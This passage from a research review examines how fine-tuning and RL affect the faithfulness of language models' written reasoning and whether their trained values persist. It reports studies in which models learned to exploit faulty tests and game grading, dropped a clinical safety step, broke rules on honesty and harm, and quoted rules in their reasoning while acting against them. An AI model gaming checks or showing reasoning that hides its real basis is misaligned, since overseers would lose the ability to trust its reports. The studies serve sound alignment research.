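Checking the reasoning for factual errors would not have revealed the problem, because the share of mentioned moves that were legal rose sharply in all three models. The Best Move model's reasoning became more accurate about the board as it became less relevant to the chosen move. Evidence on factual errors from other studies is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) cites one study in which SFT followed by RL reduced hallucinations, and another in which RL often increased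 them even after SFT.

The third model scored highest or joint highest on every measure of play and kept most of its reasoning quality, so strong play did not require unfaithful reasoning. However, this model had twice as much fine-tuning data as the others.

The benefit of Best Line also seems to depend on the amount of training. In smaller trials with 15 million tokens of SFT, reasoning quality fell from 4.7 to 3.1 with the mixed Best Line data, and from 4.2 to 2.4 with Best Line alone. The faithfulness scores are somewhat noisy. They had a correlation of 0.68 with one researcher's scores and 0.43 with another's. All the experiments used the same starting model.

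### How a few worked examples can make reasoning matter

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, varied only the number of worked examples before RL. They measured two properties of the reasoning. The first, causal importance, is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p*ₖ*, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning and p*ₖ* is the probability the model gives its final answer when it has to answer after *k* of those tokens. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much this probability differs from the one after the full reasoning. If a model already gives 69 a probability of 95% before it writes 7 × 12, its reasoning can add little and the CIR will be close to zero.

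The second property is sufficiency. Another model reads the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if that model gives the same answer both times. "7 × 12 = 84, then subtract 15" should pass. "Multiply the trays by the rolls and subtract the sales" would probably fail, because the numbers appear only in the question. The test is lenient because the two answers can match even when steps are missing.

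In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, RL without worked examples lowered the causal importance of the model's written reasoning on 19 of 40 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, models trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much as those trained to reason. RL evidently raised accuracy on these tasks without making the model rely on its written reasoning.

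Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks where both measures were close to zero. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on explanations by o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. The approximate results after RL were:

| Worked examples before RL | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

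Both measures rose during RL in the models that had seen examples, so RL strengthened the new way of reasoning. Accuracy was also higher, at 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples compared with about 30% without any. Adding either measure to the reward was another way to make the reasoning more important and more sufficient, without lowering accuracy compared with ordinary RL.

The content of the examples matters as well as their number. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics questions, either with long reasoning or with final solutions only. They then applied RL with very little data or unreliable rewards. While the reward was still rising, models trained on long reasoning more often produced reasoning that supported their answers. Further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical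 text before SFT strengthened the effect. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because the models trained on final solutions had learned to leave out the reasoning that would have justified their answers.

### Which habits survive RL?

These results support the view that the starting data sets a style and RL refines it. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes similar roles for the two stages. SFT taught a 4-billion-parameter model to reason in code but lowered its average score to 48.1%, from 62.9% for the base model prompted to use tools. RL then raised the score by 29.9 points. Responses stayed between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens long, even after the researchers raised the limit to 32,000. But in a smaller model, response length roughly doubled during the last stage of RL.

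The opposing view is that a style lasts only until RL pushes hard enough in another direction. For example, a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on R1's data increasingly mixed languages during RL when there was no language-consistency reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) found that RL could also erode a safety procedure. SFT had taught a model to ask questions before handling prescription refill requests. RL raised the average reward above the base model's, partly by cutting the number of questions, but it lowered the score on high-risk cases, where the questions mattered most. That score was 0.151 for the base model, 0.195 after SFT, and 0.032 or 0.043 after RL, depending on the method.

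RL can also train a model out of its rules of conduct by rewarding it for breaking them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow rules about honesty, avoiding harm and not gaming evaluations, and to have arbitrary preferences for certain cheeses and for America. In two experiments, they then applied RL that rewarded breaking one of the rules. The earlier training slowed the change in one experiment, but the models learned the rewarded behaviour in both.

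Some effects of the earlier training persisted outside the tasks used for RL. After learning to exploit faulty tests in programming tasks, the models still gamed the grading of text tasks only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same RL. The cheese preference mostly persisted, but the preference for America often faded, even when RL did not reward the opposite.

The same thing happened to a motive taught through mid-training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when choosing ships, even when another ship would be cheaper. In later training, the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice, so both motives earned the same reward. When the two conflicted in tests, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often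 than a control after SFT, but only 8 points more often after RL without written reasoning. Choosing the lowest price may be easier to learn than applying several rules.

Other studies suggest that the type of later training matters. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that mid-training on stories about misbehaving AI systems made a model's choices worse in similar situations, but that these effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) concludes that post-training on code may preserve values from mid-training better than post-training for helpfulness does.

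A model's written reasoning can still show traces of the starting data after that data has stopped controlling the model's choices. When the model that Baines and colleagues trained reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper ship anyway. When the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained broke the rule against harm after RL, their reasoning included an argument that the rule did not apply 92% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b after the same RL. A developer who looked only for mentions of the rules could wrongly conclude that the models still followed them.
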